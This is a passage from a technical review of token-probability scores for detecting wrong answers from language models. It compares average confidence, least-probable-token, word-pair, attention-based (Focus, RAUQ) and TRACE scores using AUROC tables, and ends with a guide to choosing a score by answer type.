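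The simplest remedy may be a separate threshold for each length group. *UMAS* (2026), a study of systems made of several cooperating language models, uses such groups to check a confidence score. It divides the questions in each of 20 settings into quarters by response length and calculates the AUROC within each quarter. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.663 over all questions and 0.560 within the quarters. The second figure is still above 0.5, perhaps because responses within a quarter differ in length.

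Braun and colleagues ran a similar check on reasoning models. When they controlled for length, the AUROC of length alone fell from 0.686 to 0.524, while their uncertainty score lost only 1.8 percentage points. A developer who corrects an average for length could use the same check to see how much of the average's performance remains.

### The least probable token

The minimum token probability avoids dilution completely. In the running example, it is 0.30 for the wrong answer and 0.80 for the right one at every length. It also works when the decisive token comes late in the answer, like the uncertain surname in "Adam Levine".

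Adding a token can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the minimum's length bias is the opposite of the average's. Suppose each token of a correct text has a 2% chance of falling below the threshold, perhaps because of unusual phrasing. If these chances are independent, the detector flags 18% of correct ten-token texts and 87% of correct hundred-token texts.

In *Lowest Span Confidence*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) propose a less extreme score than the lowest single probability. They average the token probabilities within each word, average each word with its neighbour, and take the lowest of these pair averages. One word at 0.05 between two words at 0.95 then gives 0.50 instead of 0.05, while two neighbouring words at 0.30 still give 0.30. The method uses whole words because two tokens can be two words in one place and half a word in another.

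They compared the three scores on questions answered from memory (Natural Questions and TriviaQA), questions about a passage (SQuAD and CoQA) and questions that require combining facts (HotpotQA). They also used two collections of longer responses with human labels, RAGTruth and FELM. The table gives each score's AUROC averaged over the models in each test, except for RAGTruth, where it gives the pooled figure for all 899 responses.

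| Collection | Average confidence | Least probable token | Least probable word pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.684 | 0.757 | 0.781 |
| TriviaQA | 0.803 | 0.823 | 0.837 |
| SQuAD | 0.559 | 0.718 | 0.769 |
| CoQA | 0.509 | 0.693 | 0.760 |
| HotpotQA | 0.653 | 0.673 | 0.718 |
| RAGTruth (human labels) | 0.473 | 0.428 | 0.587 |
| FELM (human labels) | 0.573 | 0.490 | 0.596 |

The first five rows probably overstate how well the minimum performs. Marking answers by word overlap, with a cut-off of 0.5, tends to reject long answers, which favours the minimum over the average. This marking could also explain why average confidence did worse than guessing on SQuAD and CoQA for two of the four models. Qiao and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the first four tests with marks based on sentence similarity, but that kind of marking can also favour short answers.

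With human labels, the minimum had an AUROC below 0.5 on both collections, which is worse than guessing. Rare but correct words in long responses could make it no better than guessing, but they wouldn't push it below 0.5 on their own. RAGTruth mixes answers, summaries and descriptions of data, so the pooled figure may partly reflect differences between these kinds of text. The word-pair score did better, but its AUROC of just below 0.6 is still weak.

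Scoring words in pairs also makes a one-word error in a full sentence harder to detect, because the averaging that reduces the effect of a stray word reduces the effect of a wrong one too. If the only wrong word is "Sydney" at 0.30 and the word before it is "is" at 0.97, the pair scores 0.64.

Xu and colleagues found a smaller difference between the minimum and the average. On TriviaQA, the minimum had an AUROC of 0.795, between those of the average and the first token. Over their four tasks, the minimum had an AUROC of 0.717 and the average 0.719.

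### The first few tokens, or only the name

A mean over the first k tokens is the first-token score when k is 1 and approaches the average as k grows. Its advantage is that answer length beyond k tokens doesn't affect the score. With k = 3, the wrong answer in the running example scores 0.66 whether it has three tokens or eight, and the right one scores 0.92. Length still affects the scores of answers shorter than k tokens, so the one-token wrong answer still scores 0.30.

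Scoring the first k tokens, with k small but above 1, can include a surname that distinguishes two people with the same first name. This may be why, in Xu and colleagues' comparison, the entropy of the first few tokens held up better across tasks than first-token probability. Seo and colleagues found that the correlation fell as they included more tokens, which is a reason to keep k small.

*MTRE* (2025) uses up to ten tokens to detect errors by models that describe images. A trained classifier assigns each token a probability p, and the detector adds up ln(p / (1 − p)). An uninformative token, with p = 0.5, adds zero to this total, whereas an easy token pulls an average towards its own value. Training the classifier requires labelled examples, and the ten-token limit can exclude a late error.

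In a full sentence, the useful tokens may not be near the start. A detector can find the name that answers the question and average over only that name's tokens. Suppose the five words before "Sydney" have a probability of 0.75 each and "Sydney" has 0.40. The whole sentence averages 0.68, while the name scores 0.40. Averaging over the name removes the effect of filler but not of a long name. An eight-token wrong name still averages 0.85, so the name's first token or its sequence probability would be a better choice.

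Yeh and colleagues' test on ChatGPT's biographies comes close to this, but their units included function words as well as names, and they didn't score each unit's first token separately. Snel and Oh's results make that a natural next test.

### Weighting tokens by importance

A weighted average keeps every token but reduces the influence of unimportant ones. The best-known version, TokenSAR, weights each token by how much the meaning of the text changes when that token is removed. As *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* explains, these weights replace the uniform weight of 1/T in an ordinary average of T tokens. If the first token of the eight-token wrong answer had half of the total weight, the score would fall from 0.85 to 0.54.

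Yeh and colleagues tested SAR, which uses this kind of weighting, and another method, Focus, on the biographies. The table gives results with probabilities from Llama 3 8B. The last two columns use the threshold that best balanced the two percentages.

| Score | AUROC | Flagged units that were false | False units flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
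| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

SAR was better than plain log-probability but missed about half of the false units. One reason is that removing part of a name often barely changes the sentence's meaning. In "Santa Cruz", either word alone still suggests the place, so SAR gives both words a low weight even though the name carries the information.

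Claim-conditioned probability addresses a different weakness, which is that probability can be split among several wordings. At each step, a second model picks out which of the ten most likely tokens agree with the written one and which contradict it. The score is the share of probability on the tokens that agree. This should help when "Saint" and "St" begin the same name, but in this test the score had the same AUROC as log-probability, and its best threshold flagged every unit.

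The evidence on weighting whole answers is mixed. Xu and colleagues found mean AUROCs of 0.739 for TokenSAR and 0.754 for the similar method MARS, against 0.719 for the plain average. Both methods were most useful in arithmetic, where they reached 0.84. But Qiao and colleagues found that MARS scored 13 to 16 percentage points below their word-pair score over four sets of questions, though their marking may have contributed to the gap.

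For answers that follow long reasoning, *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) selects tokens by attention, the weights a model uses to draw on earlier text when it predicts the next token. The method starts from the final answer and finds the reasoning tokens with the most attention, then the tokens that influenced those, and so on until it finds no new ones. Selecting tokens this way could exclude padding, but it requires access to the model's internals.

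### Passing uncertainty forward

Focus also uses attention, but to carry doubt from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the easy remainder of a wrong name inherits some of the uncertainty of its beginning. Its score for token i is

sᵢ = hᵢ + 0.9 × (attention-weighted average of the earlier tokens' scores).

Here hᵢ combines the token's negative log-probability with a measure based on entropy, after adjusting the probabilities for how common each word is. Tokens that aren't keywords, such as "is" and "to", score zero.

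In a simplified version of the score, hᵢ is just the negative log-probability and each token attends only to the one before it. In the running example, the first token of the wrong answer then scores 1.20. The second scores 0.02 by itself, plus 0.9 × 1.20 from the first, for a total of 1.10. This raises the average uncertainty over eight tokens from 0.17 to 0.92 for the wrong answer, and from 0.05 to 0.22 for the right one. The difference between the two is now 0.70, closer to the 0.98 between the one-token answers.

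Focus had the highest AUROC in the biography test, and Yeh and colleagues report that it was best in every model family they tried. But not all of its lead comes from passing uncertainty forward. Ignoring function words would raise the AUROC by itself, because about 31% of proper nouns and 36% of numbers were in false units, compared with 12% of prepositions. The published comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

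Even at its best threshold, Focus raised more false alarms than correct ones. It marked "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale" as doubtful when both were right. Passing uncertainty forward reduced missed errors near the ends of sentences but made false alarms more common there, because uncertainty about an earlier, unrelated word can make a correct name look doubtful.

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) proposes a newer method, RAUQ, for the same purpose. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes the steps. In each layer of the model, RAUQ selects the attention head (one of several parallel attention mechanisms) that attends most strongly to the preceding token. It combines each token's probability with the confidence carried over from the previous step, averages the negative logarithms of the results, and uses the highest layer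 average as the score. Averaging can still dilute the effect of a low-probability token, but less than it does in an ordinary average, because that token also lowers the confidence calculated for the tokens after it.

### Scoring the whole sequence

TRACE, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, combines three summaries of the token scores:

risk = 0.40 × D + 0.40 × M + 0.20 × L.

D is an average of entropy weighted toward earlier tokens. M is the highest entropy over any window of four tokens, which preserves a local peak. L is the summed negative log-probability divided by the fourth root of the answer's length, which is a compromise between the sum and the average. Confidence is exp(−risk).

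In the running example, L is 1.20 for the short wrong answer, 0.80 for the long wrong answer, and 0.22 for both right answers. Unlike full division, dividing by the fourth root therefore keeps both wrong answers above both right ones.

Xu and colleagues give direct evidence that a local peak in risk contains information the average loses. They divided answers into three groups by average risk, then split each group by how far the highest local risk exceeded the average. In the group with the lowest average risk, 22% of the answers with small peaks were wrong, compared with 55% of those with large peaks. The answers with large peaks also had a slightly higher average risk, but this difference seems too small to explain the gap in error rates.

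TRACE had an AUROC of 0.835 on TriviaQA, against 0.811 for sequence probability and 0.806 for the first token. Its mean over the four tasks was 0.772, against 0.758 for sequence probability. The gain is modest but requires no extra answers or labels. Moving the token scores to different positions lowered the mean to 0.755, so the position of the uncertainty matters. The mean stayed between 0.766 and 0.773 as the length exponent varied from 0 (the sum) to 1 (the average), perhaps because L has only a fifth of the weight.

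A trained version, TRACE+, uses logistic regression on similar features, including answer length, and reached an AUROC of 0.792. It needs enough labelled answers to do well. When trained on 5% of the data, it reached only 0.739, below sequence probability, but it beat sequence probability when trained on 20% or more. When Xu and colleagues trained it on three tasks and tested it on the fourth, it ranked answers about as well as the best existing score, but its probabilities were often poorly calibrated.

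They also divided answers into short, medium and long, and write that TRACE+ had the highest AUROC in each group. But in their table, MARS had 0.752 for long answers and both versions of TRACE had 0.741.

### Choosing a score by type of answer

No study compares all these scores on all the common types of answer, so choosing one requires both measured results and reasoning. For single names, the tests by Gabriel and Wang and by Xu and colleagues support the first token, and Xu and colleagues' test also supports sequence probability. For numbers, Xu and colleagues compared 92 wrong answers, mostly arithmetic, with right answers of similar length. The highest entropy in a short window had an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.845 for sequence probability. Xu and colleagues didn't test dates separately.

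The costs below assume that the model's token probabilities are available.

| Type of answer | Suitable score | Cost | Main error | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single name | First answer token, or sequence probability | One answer; the first-token score also needs a rule to skip set phrases | Misses confident false names | Experiments |
| Names with shared openings | Least probable token in the name | One answer | Misses a wrong surname that the model finds nearly certain | Reasoning |
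| Date or number | Highest entropy in a short window | One answer, with the full distribution at each step | Flags a right value that the model could have written in several formats | Experiment for numbers; reasoning for dates |
| Full sentence | First token or sequence probability of the name only | A rule or second model to find the name | Scores the wrong words if the search fails | Reasoning |
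| Long text | Focus, applied to each name or number | Access to attention weights, a keyword tagger and word frequencies | Flags many correct names | Experiment on biographies |
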